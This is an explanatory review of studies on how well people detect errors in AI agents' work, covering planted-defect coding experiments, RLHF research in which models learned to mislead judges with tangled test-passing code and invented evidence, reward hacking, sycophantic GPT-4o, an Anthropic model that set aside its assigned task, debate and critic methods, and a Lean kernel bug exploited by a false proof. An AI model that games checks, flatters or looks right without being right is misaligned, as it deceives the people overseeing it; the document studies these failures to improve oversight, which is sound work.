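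The little direct evidence falls within the same broad range. Magentic-UI users who checked finished tasks recognized 39% or 65% of the agent's wrong answers, depending on the display. Some researchers have since planted defects in AI-written code. A detection rate of 30% to 60% is a reasonable first guess for one person checking work they understand, but an employer would do better to measure the rate.

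For that, the planted errors should resemble the AI's own. Evans and colleagues planted real cancers they already knew about, and an employer could save mistakes an AI has made and put them back into later work. The employer would need to update the collection regularly, because a new model may make different mistakes, and practice at spotting the old ones might help no more than practice with Ts helped people find Os.

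## Programmers checking a coding agent's silent defects

A coding agent writes and edits programs on request, and the user has to decide whether they work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted defects in an agent's code to measure how often people caught them. Each of the 36 participants had six short Python programming tasks. The agent's first attempt was correct in two tasks, failed visibly in two, and contained a silent defect in two.

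To finish each task, participants had to get the code through automatic checks. Code with a visible failure didn't pass, and a comment explained what was wrong, but code with a silent defect passed. The researchers told everyone at the start that the checks covered only basic functions and couldn't guarantee that the code was right. Participants could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

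One participant didn't do the last task, which left 71 silent defects. Participants found and fixed 28 of them, or 39%. That is close to the 37% of planted errors that Anderson's inspectors found in a spreadsheet.

### How a wrong program passes its checks

In the billing task, the agent had to write code that calculated how much each member owed from records of approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The code should have subtracted refunds from approved charges and ignored cancelled charges. Instead, it treated refunds like cancelled charges and ignored both.

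If a member has approved charges of *A* and refunds of *R*, the correct total is *A* − *R*, but the defective code returns *A*. A test with no refunds therefore can't reveal the defect. For example, if a member has $50 of approved charges and $20 of cancelled ones, the defective code correctly returns $50. A participant who ran this test would have sensibly checked whether the code excludes cancelled charges, but would have learned nothing about how it handles refunds.

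A $50 charge with a $50 refund should come to zero, but the defective code returns $50. This test makes the error obvious, but someone has to think of it. Nine of the 12 people who faced this defect fixed it. Other defects were much harder:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 |
| Tags | Merges labels such as "HIIT" and "hiit", then separates them again when sorting | 6 of 12 |
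| Waitlist | Keeps the request listed first for each member, even if another came earlier | 5 of 11 |
| Equipment | Keeps the reading listed first for each machine, even if another is more recent | 4 of 12 |
| Attendance | Drops members from the list for a class if they have already attended another | 3 of 12 |
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes in the same room into one | 1 of 12 |

The conflicts defect came from a single character. The code merged two classes if the second started before *or exactly when* the first ended, so it turned a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 into one class from 9 to 11. Only a test with back-to-back classes would show this. People may also find it easier to remember that refunds reduce a bill than to think about back-to-back classes.

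The overall rate of 39% therefore depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose. Without the conflicts task it would have been 46%, and without the billing task 32%. Two thirds of the agent's first attempts were wrong, which is probably a higher share than most programmers see at work and should have made participants more suspicious. But the tasks had no real consequences, and one participant admitted trying less hard because of that.

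### Where the checking broke down

Few participants simply accepted a passing result. For 65 of the 71 silent defects, they did something more, such as running an example or asking the agent a question. The researchers traced what happened to each defect:

| Outcome | Defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Checked only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
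| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

General checks included rerunning the supplied example and telling the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. Such checks are unlikely to expose a defect that the supplied checks missed, even though they take effort and can feel diligent.

Participants noticed 32 of the 71 defects, so the detection rate *d* was 45%. They fixed 28 of those 32, so *c*, the chance that a noticed defect was fixed, was 88%. Participants had not noticed 39 of the 43 defects that remained in the code, so an agent that carried out every correction perfectly could have helped with only the other four.

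Experienced programmers also rely on passing tests. Of the 17 experienced developers Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, some treated test results as a guarantee of correct code. The developers also tried to prevent errors by limiting what an agent could do and planning the work with it. The laboratory tasks left little room for prevention, so the experiment mostly measures how well people review finished code.

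Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first half of the experiment, a round of three tasks, and 18 of 35 in the second. In the second round they chose better checks and understood the results better, though they were no more likely to make extra checks. They produced evidence of a defect 15 times in the first round and recognized it 11 times, compared with 20 and 19 times in the second.

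The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks. It may have come from practice or from feedback, since the researchers showed participants between rounds how their first three solutions had done. One participant said an unexpected failure had made them suspect a trap. Someone using an agent at work may never learn which defects they missed, so the first round's 28% may be a better guide to everyday checking.

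Programming skill seemed to matter too. People who rated themselves as beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39%, and advanced programmers 57%. The exact rates are unreliable because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part, and the beginners fixed two defects and the advanced programmers eight. The trend is still plausible. The less experienced programmers weren't correspondingly less confident. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

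### Feeling sure and feeling careful

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met every requirement. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a defect. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. The averages were still close in the second round, after participants had learned their results, at 4.22 and 3.94.

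Participants' confidence was very little help in judging whether their code was right. This is one of the experiment's firmer results. It appears in both rounds, and average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 on all six tasks even though the share of defects fixed ranged from 8% to 75%.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for defects that participants fixed and 3.49 for the rest. Of the sixteen people who fixed only one of their two silent defects, ten said they had been more thorough with the one they fixed. But the ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks, because someone who usually answered 5 hadn't necessarily checked more carefully than someone who usually answered 3. Participants also gave the ratings after the task, and finding a defect probably makes people feel that they were thorough.

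Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. This gap is very unlikely to be chance, but the longer time includes fixing the defect and testing the new code. More time helps only if people use it to think of the right test, and the tasks that took longest didn't have the highest success rates. People spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the billing task, where most of them fixed the defect, and 8.7 minutes on the conflicts task, where almost nobody did.

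The researchers also recorded participants' eye movements with smart glasses and their heart rate and breathing with a watch, but none of these measurements reliably predicted who would catch a defect. A programmer can look straight at a defect and not see it, whereas the cameras Uber installed after the Tempe crash only had to detect drivers looking away from the road. Pauses in typing were a better sign. Participants spent 62% of their time not typing when they fixed a defect and 43% when they didn't. They may have been reading or thinking during the pauses.

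### Whether a visible failure makes people look harder

Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 regular AI users. One said an AI had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. Several others also realized only when something went wrong that they were checking too little.

The experiment tested whether this renewed attention lasts. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a failure briefly makes people more watchful and that a single success may undo the effect.

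The results don't fit this explanation very well. If a failure briefly made people more watchful, the detection rate should rise and then return to normal. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure and 50% of those straight afterwards, which is only a modest rise. But they fixed just 9% of those that came after a correct task, and a temporary increase in watchfulness can't explain a rate so far below 39%.

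The 11 defects in the low group came from only six people. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but chance could still account for much of it, and they call the result suggestive. With the two groups combined, participants did about as well after a visible failure as before one. A visible failure clearly prompts people to fix it, but this experiment gives only weak evidence that seeing one helps them find the next silent defect.

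Even if the effect is real, better agents may trigger it less often. An agent that runs the tests before handing over its code can fix many visible failures itself, so its user would see fewer signs that it makes mistakes, although the silent defects would remain.

### A clearer display of the agent's work

If people miss errors because an agent's work is hard to follow, a clearer display might help. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried this at Microsoft Research in three studies of Magentic-UI, the web-browsing agent from the pizza example, with 12 people in each. In the first study, people using the agent with its ordinary log got a wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts at the aquarium question and in 5 of 10 attempts to collect a website's tuna recipes. Many complained that the log was long and repetitive.

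The second study, which compared a flowchart with a list of requirements and assumptions, also tested a written summary linked to screenshots. People recognized 52% of wrong answers with the summary, more than with the flowchart but fewer than with the list.

For the third study, the researchers combined the best features into a new display. It marked each task requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and listed the agent's assumptions. Clicking an item showed the matching part of the log and the relevant screenshot. Each person judged four finished answers with the new display and four with the ordinary log, and half of the answers were wrong.

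Accuracy rose from 73% with the ordinary log to 77% with the new display, or from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers (54%) with either display. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, since people rejected right answers twice with the ordinary log and never with the new display.

People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the log. With so few people, this difference could be chance. When people missed an error, their confidence that the answer was right averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the log. This difference is based on 11 misses per display and is barely statistically significant.

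The green ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the checklist by hand from the agent's log of its own work, so a requirement wrongly logged as met still got a tick. The checklist and the log therefore shared a source, like the *Royal Majesty*'s chart and radar map. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

### Who caught the errors at an X-ray beamline

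These experiments used short, artificial tasks. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) studied real work at Brookhaven National Laboratory. One scientist used a team of AI agents to run three experiments at a beamline, a station where intense X-rays are directed at a sample. A lead agent took the scientist's instructions and assigned work to four specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analyzed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results.

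The researchers kept every message, then used an AI model to identify each correction and trace who had made the error and who had caught it. Across the three experiments, the totals were:

| | Errors introduced | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist | 21 | 57 |
| Lead agent | 190 | 176 |
| Specialist agents | 145 | 159 |
| Source not identified | 36 | |
| Total | 392 | 392 |

The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but caught 15% of these errors. The agents also often caught the scientist's mistakes, such as a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten. More than a third of the corrections only corrected a mistaken statement and needed no change to code or settings.

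In one case, the scientist caught a fault that the lead agent had missed. The scientist had asked for measurements that could be as little as 0.01 millimeters apart, and the lead agent checked the setting and confirmed that it was in place. But the scientist looked at a plot of the actual measurements and noticed that the points still lay on a grid with 0.05 millimeter spacing. One of the specialist agents then found and fixed the fault in the code.

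These numbers don't give a detection rate, because the audit counts an error only if somebody caught it. The table would look the same whether the team made 400 errors and caught 98% of them or made 800 and caught 49%. The scientist's 15% isn't a detection rate either, because an agent may have caught errors that the scientist would have found alone.

The labels seem fairly reliable. A person who reviewed 21 of the reconstructed corrections agreed with every step in 18. But the data cover only one scientist at one beamline, so the shares could easily be different for another team.

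### Whether overseeing agents weakens the overseer

The experiments measured how well people check an agent's work over an hour or so. Margaret Mitchell and Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face and Samir Passi of Data & Society worry about what happens over months or years. Their 2026 paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that "oversight degrades the overseer".

An agent can produce plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can read them, and it may ask for approval so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. People who hand over their work also get less practice at it, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators, and so become worse at judging whether it was done well.

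Developers often train AI models on people's reactions to the models' output. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training on those approvals could reward agents for work that discourages close checking. People would then check even less, and their approvals would become a worse guide to quality. Mitchell and colleagues suggest this loop but don't show that it has happened.

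The evidence for skill loss is also limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study that reports a risk of skill loss among doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, but other changes could have affected the doctors' performance. They also cite initial evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with an AI, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors those people would catch. Other support comes from users who say that supervising an agent is dull. None of this shows whether people who oversee agents for months catch fewer errors than they did at the start.

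The coding experiment offers a little evidence against the idea that agents erode programming skill, since people who often gave agents long tasks fixed about as many silent defects as people who seldom did. But with only 36 participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and better programmers may use agents more, which could hide a loss of skill. If agents do erode skill, the gap between advanced programmers and beginners suggests that the loss would matter.

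Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that a person must follow as they happen. This difference makes the job harder, but it doesn't show that people can't get better at it. Participants in the coding experiment improved between rounds, which suggests that people can learn to check better, at least in the short term and when told how they did.

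Fieldwork in a biology laboratory supports a related argument, that agents often don't give people the information they need to oversee them. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, followed researchers who were testing how well agents analyzed videos of fruit flies. One task was to compare the flies' speed with a light on and off. The agent should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and would have passed a check of the output alone.

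In this case, the researchers still had the skill to recognize the mistake as soon as they looked at how the agent had reached its answer. Passi and Singh argue that companies give users pause buttons and approval prompts but not enough help to understand what an agent is doing. In another example, five agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer a simple question about where US presidents were born. The answer was two city names, and few people would read that many messages to check it.

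Passi and Singh recommend letting users click on any part of an agent's output to see the steps behind it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that worked in much this way, and people caught no more errors with it. Plotting the data may be more useful than a better view of the agent's steps. One biologist plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should move in opposite directions as it walks. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But if an agent mixes up two programming languages, one that numbers video frames from zero and another that starts at one, every label shifts by a frame and the plot still looks plausible.

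Passi co-wrote both these papers and the interview study with developers, which Mitchell and colleagues cite as evidence. The three works therefore corroborate one another less than works by three separate teams would.

Mitchell and colleagues propose many remedies, including regular practice without AI, rotating people between tasks and having them record their own judgment before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work and giving overseers who start to miss them a break or retraining. An employer who planted errors of similar difficulty throughout a year would also learn whether its overseers were getting worse at catching them.

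## People judging AI answers beyond their own expertise

People often ask AI systems questions about law, medicine or science that they couldn't answer themselves, and AI developers depend on people to judge the replies well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If the raters overlook an error, training rewards the model for making it.

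Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects people's ability to judge a model's answers. One small model answered questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. Another wrote Python programs to solve difficult puzzles. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to judge each reading answer, with the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. Participants earned more money for correct judgments.

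| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general human preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, the models were hardly any more accurate, but people approved their work more often. For programs, the detection rate fell from 70% to 52%. The judges were trying as hard as before. They used the full three minutes on answers to reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs written after the training.

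Before RLHF, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. In a pilot study, people checking programs usually wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests available. It learned to write tangled programs that passed tests like these. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the puzzle's official tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program.

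Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, later examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. The code cut each passage so short that the reading model usually lacked the information needed to answer, and the model that assigned the rewards wasn't given the passage. When they fixed these problems in one reading experiment and used a newer model, training made its answers more accurate. They didn't repeat the human evaluation. Wen's team replied that cutting long texts is common in training and that real raters often can't read a whole article either.

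The bugs make the experiment weak evidence about ordinary RLHF. But they don't change what happened when people judged the answers, so the experiment still shows that a model can become more convincing without becoming more accurate, and that people may not notice even when they are working hard for a bonus.

### How training can hide errors

This can happen without any intent to deceive. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some bugs, but they also stop the software from reporting others. Both kinds of change reduce the messages, so the executive pays for both. The dashboard looks better, but customers have the same trouble as before.

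Judges' approval can conceal errors they don't notice. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 400 of them wrong, and judges approve all but the 240 wrong answers they notice. Training then replaces 216 of those 240 answers. Each replacement may be right, or it may be wrong in a way that judges don't notice.

| | Before training | All 216 become right | Half become right, half become hidden errors | All 216 become hidden errors |
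|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 600 | 816 | 708 | 600 |
| Errors judges notice | 240 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Errors judges miss | 160 | 160 | 268 | 376 |
| Answers approved | 760 | 976 | 976 | 976 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 13% | 8% | 6% |

Approval rises to 98% in all three cases, so a developer who looks only at approval can't tell them apart. The detection rate also falls in all three. This drop is harmless if every visible error becomes a correct answer, because judges then miss the same 160 errors as before. If every visible error becomes a hidden one, they miss 376.

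The outcome depends on whether it is easier for the model to learn to be right or to look right. When Wen's team rewarded models for actual correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. The corrected reading experiment also fits this, since a model can only learn to look right unless it has seen enough of the passage to win approval by being right. Harder tasks probably push models toward looking right.

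*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier research which found that human raters tend to prefer answers that match their own beliefs. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because the model flattered users so much that it became unreliable. Flattery that heavy is easy to notice, but a milder version might have earned good ratings and stayed in use.

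Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" because it makes the remaining problems harder to see. To the objection that companies reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity has survived, he replies that people in the twentieth century had too little power to wipe out the species easily. He also grants that RLHF will probably fix some problems in the short term, and the argument depends heavily on how many.

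### Why AI research may be harder to check

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, is worried about the same effect in AI safety research. Developers may use AI agents to work out whether the next generation of AI is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that these agents could produce a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even without trying to sabotage it. Much of the work consists of judgments that are hard to test, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one.

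They give four reasons why reviewers may miss more errors in this research than in research by people:

- Training on human approval leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't. For example, an agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could give the test away to the model under study.
- A solution may depend on arguments that people can't follow.
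- Agents with the same training may make the same mistakes, so their results support one another less than they seem to.

Ten papers that agree may be little better evidence than one if they all depend on the same assumption. Similarly, the *Royal Majesty*'s chart and radar map agreed because both relied on the same GPS receiver.

Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's AI errors are fairly easy to catch and that human scientists make lasting mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But a wrong safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous AI before anyone found the mistake.

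The first reason seems the strongest, since Wen's experiment shows the effect on a small scale. The second is less certain, because a strange mistake may also stand out. None of the four shows how large the difference from human research would be.

Expert reviewers wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings.

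### Whether checking is easier than doing

The hopeful view is that checking work is usually easier than doing it. Most people can tell whether a refrigerator is cold, though few could build one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) point out in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* that RLHF takes advantage of this, because people can typically judge an answer faster than they could write a good one. Jan Leike, a co-author, has long based research plans on the idea.

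In an online dispute over the claim, skeptics offered a counterexample from computer science. Anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether any given program will stop. Defenders answered that a customer who asks for a program that stops and receives a baffling one can send it back and ask for one that obviously stops.

Showing the work can also make checking much easier. Finding out by hand whether 8,633 is the product of two primes takes some effort. Someone who is given the factors 89 and 97 can quickly confirm it by multiplying them and checking that each is prime. The difference in effort is far greater for numbers hundreds of digits long.

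Skeptics have a better case when a fault could be anywhere. A security flaw could be in any line of a program, so a checker has to examine every line. Defenders reply that another AI can do the searching, because people can usually confirm a flaw once it has been pointed out. That works for the flaws the AI finds, but the customer also wants to know that no others remain, and confirming a hundred reported flaws doesn't show this. Everyday experience is a poor guide to how well people catch faults, because they remember the ones they caught and may never learn about the ones they missed.

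### AI critics

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether an AI could look for mistakes in place of a person. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code from ChatGPT, and other contractors, with a median of five years' Python experience, reviewed it. The reviewers spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught substantially more of the planted bugs than they did.

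CriticGPT also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its critiques caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone, with fewer false alarms. False alarms matter because someone who can't judge a critique may "correct" work that was already right.

In another test, the researchers ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor rechecked the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that there was a serious fault. When a second person rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they found a serious fault in 6% of cases. The comparison exaggerates how much a critique helps someone see a fault, because CriticGPT had also selected which answers to recheck, though that selection is useful in itself.

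Newer AI critics can find most of the errors planted in a scientific paper. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. *BMJ* reviewers reported about 30% of planted major errors, though in different papers. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so the systems may be less useful than these scores suggest. The seven errors that no system found were all deletions from the papers.

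AI critics may be most useful alongside people. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compares four Claude agents with human reviewers on 72 data-analysis projects. The two groups found largely different problems. The agents were good at finding technical mistakes that people overlooked, while people were better at judging what the results meant.

Someone still has to decide whether a critique is right. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists rated AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. One scientist made the same comment on three criticisms in a row: "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable." The criticisms may well have been right, but the scientist approved them because they sounded sensible. Wen's judges accepted wrong answers for the same reason.

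### Letting two AIs argue

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a person chooses between them. The method relies on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this with 68 people who judged claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were skeptical. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser, randomly assigned to argue the right or wrong side, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%. When people began with the right answer and the single adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 49% of the time.

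*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again made no meaningful difference. Random guessing would have scored 50%, so people who saw the debate did only 7.6 percentage points better than chance. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident voters, brought accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy.

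Confidence was a better guide to accuracy here than in the coding experiment. People who were at least 85% sure after a debate were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident. Debate helped AI judges less consistently. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85% to 79%.

Debate might also change which errors training produces. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Carro and colleagues report the first evidence that training through debate reduces reward hacking (earning a reward without doing the task properly). Their experiment used AI feedback instead of human ratings, and they note that debaters in other work learned to exploit the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarizes tests with four games, in which debate did best among the oversight methods, but every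 method worked less well as the supervised AI became stronger.

### An adviser that is usually right

A single adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to improve on, but in practice people know that the AI is usually right, which can bias them before they start checking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this situation in two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (2025), presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. The questions covered medicine, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers, and the AI was right 75% of the time.

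In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then talked to an AI model and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but accepting the AI's original answer every time would have given them 75%. Half of the people first read AI-written arguments for both sides. They did better than the other half on questions the AI had got wrong, but their overall accuracy wasn't significantly higher.

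The second experiment gave people much more time, about 20 minutes of online research per question. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and half also saw a list of questions the same AI had written to help them check it. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without. People's confidence in the AI's answer rose after their research even when the answer was wrong, though it rose more when the answer was right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed any of the AI's claims took this as support for its conclusion.

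Ten other people did the same research without AI and averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. With only ten people, this proves little, but it suggests that good researchers could have scored higher than the AI.

Some arithmetic shows why it is hard for a non-expert to improve on a good adviser. On a question with two answers, rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of right answers that the person rejects. The person's accuracy is higher than the AI's only if

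*e·d* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If *e* is 25% and *d* is 40%, the person does better than accepting every answer as long as they reject fewer than 13% of the right ones. If the AI improves and *e* drops to 5%, that limit falls to about 2%. A non-expert who can't be that accurate would get more answers right by accepting everything, but then nobody would be checking the AI. These limits matter less when a rejection only sends the answer to an expert for a second look.

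### When a non-expert can check an expert's work

A non-expert can check some work by trying it out. For example, someone who knows nothing about programming can see that a website won't load. Physical evidence also seems to help people judge debates. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on it, though the sample was small. But trying something out reveals only the faults that appear under the conditions tested.

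Splitting the work into parts can help when a person can't judge the whole. One of Recchia's questions asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed by one word, which the AI claimed meant "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Someone who had never heard of Lojban could check this by looking up both words. But experts thought only about 40% of the AI's suggested research questions were likely to help a non-expert. Splitting works best in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a suitably written proof. In law, deciding which rule applies may take as much expertise as answering the original question. Bowkis and colleagues add that even if every part is right, someone may put the parts together wrongly.

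Comparing answers is another option. If two AIs disagree, a person can tell that at least one is wrong, even without knowing which. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the two may share a mistake. People can also compare a single AI's answers with one another. In Recchia's first experiment, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations where the AI's original answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they got the AI to contradict itself, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. Comparing a single AI's answers won't work if the AI is consistently wrong, and the arguments Wen's reading model gave for its wrong answers became more consistent after training on approval.

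## Computer-checked proofs of AI mathematics

Mathematicians can write a proof so that a computer can check every step, so finding a faulty step no longer depends on anyone's attention. Much of the mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 is written this way, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that Levent Alpöge published in November.

The usual language for such proofs is Lean, in which the statement of a theorem and its proof are both code. Here is a very small theorem:

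```
theorem swap (a b : ℕ) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
```

The statement, before the `:=`, means that *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a* for any natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). The proof, after the `:=`, applies a theorem from Lean's library, `Nat.add_comm`, to *a* and *b*. A small program called the kernel works out what that application proves and compares the result with the statement. Here they match, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the last two letters were swapped, the application would prove *b* + *a* = *a* + *b*, and the kernel would reject the proof, although any reader could see that the two equations are equivalent.

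A long proof consists of many steps, each based on axioms or on theorems the kernel has already accepted. The kernel checks only the finished proof, so it doesn't matter how an AI found it. Human checkers miss more errors when errors are rare, but the kernel doesn't. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, and the kernel checks the last line as strictly as the first. Checking a proof this long takes a powerful computer. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, describes how its author ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

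### Two results from Anthropic's models

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, with proofs in Lean. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found the results. Lattice cryptography, a leading way to resist future quantum computers, protects data with hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. The main result shows that a quantum computer could solve certain problems about lattices with extra algebraic structure in far fewer steps than researchers had thought, once the problems are large enough. Other results strengthen the case that lattices without this structure are secure.

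An internal Anthropic model had also found an algorithm that refutes two long-standing assumptions in computer science. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents the result. One assumption concerns deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and decades of research had brought only slight improvements. The new algorithm takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. The other concerns finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, where the exponent falls from 3 to 2.9995.

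An Anthropic employee asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm in a session with no human input. Anthropic then shared it with Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who had tried similar approaches without success. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, connected it to known results and worked out which other problems it speeds up. After they finished the paper, an Anthropic model certified its main results in Lean.

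The Lean kernel's check is a very strong reason to believe the main theorems. The experts put the argument in a form other researchers can follow and use, and extended it beyond what the Lean code covers. For example, the paper has versions of the algorithms for real numbers that aren't among the results Anthropic certified, so confidence in those versions still depends on people reading the proofs.

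Richard DeMillo, a computer scientist, objects to treating a kernel's approval as final. He argues on his blog, Number 10, that human debate and scrutiny make mathematics reliable. The blog's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) also points out that the Lean versions of the lattice papers differ from the written papers in places, which Anthropic itself lists. Debate is a good way to check whether a theorem is the one people wanted, though it is poorly suited to finding one bad step among 13 million lines.

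### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is software and can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open question about a simple rule for generating numbers. Lean accepted the proof, but it was wrong. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. Three days later, another researcher reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

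The false proof had also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker. Nanoda had the check that the kernel lacked, but the old version had a different bug, and the proof exploited both bugs. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its developer had modeled that part on the kernel's code.

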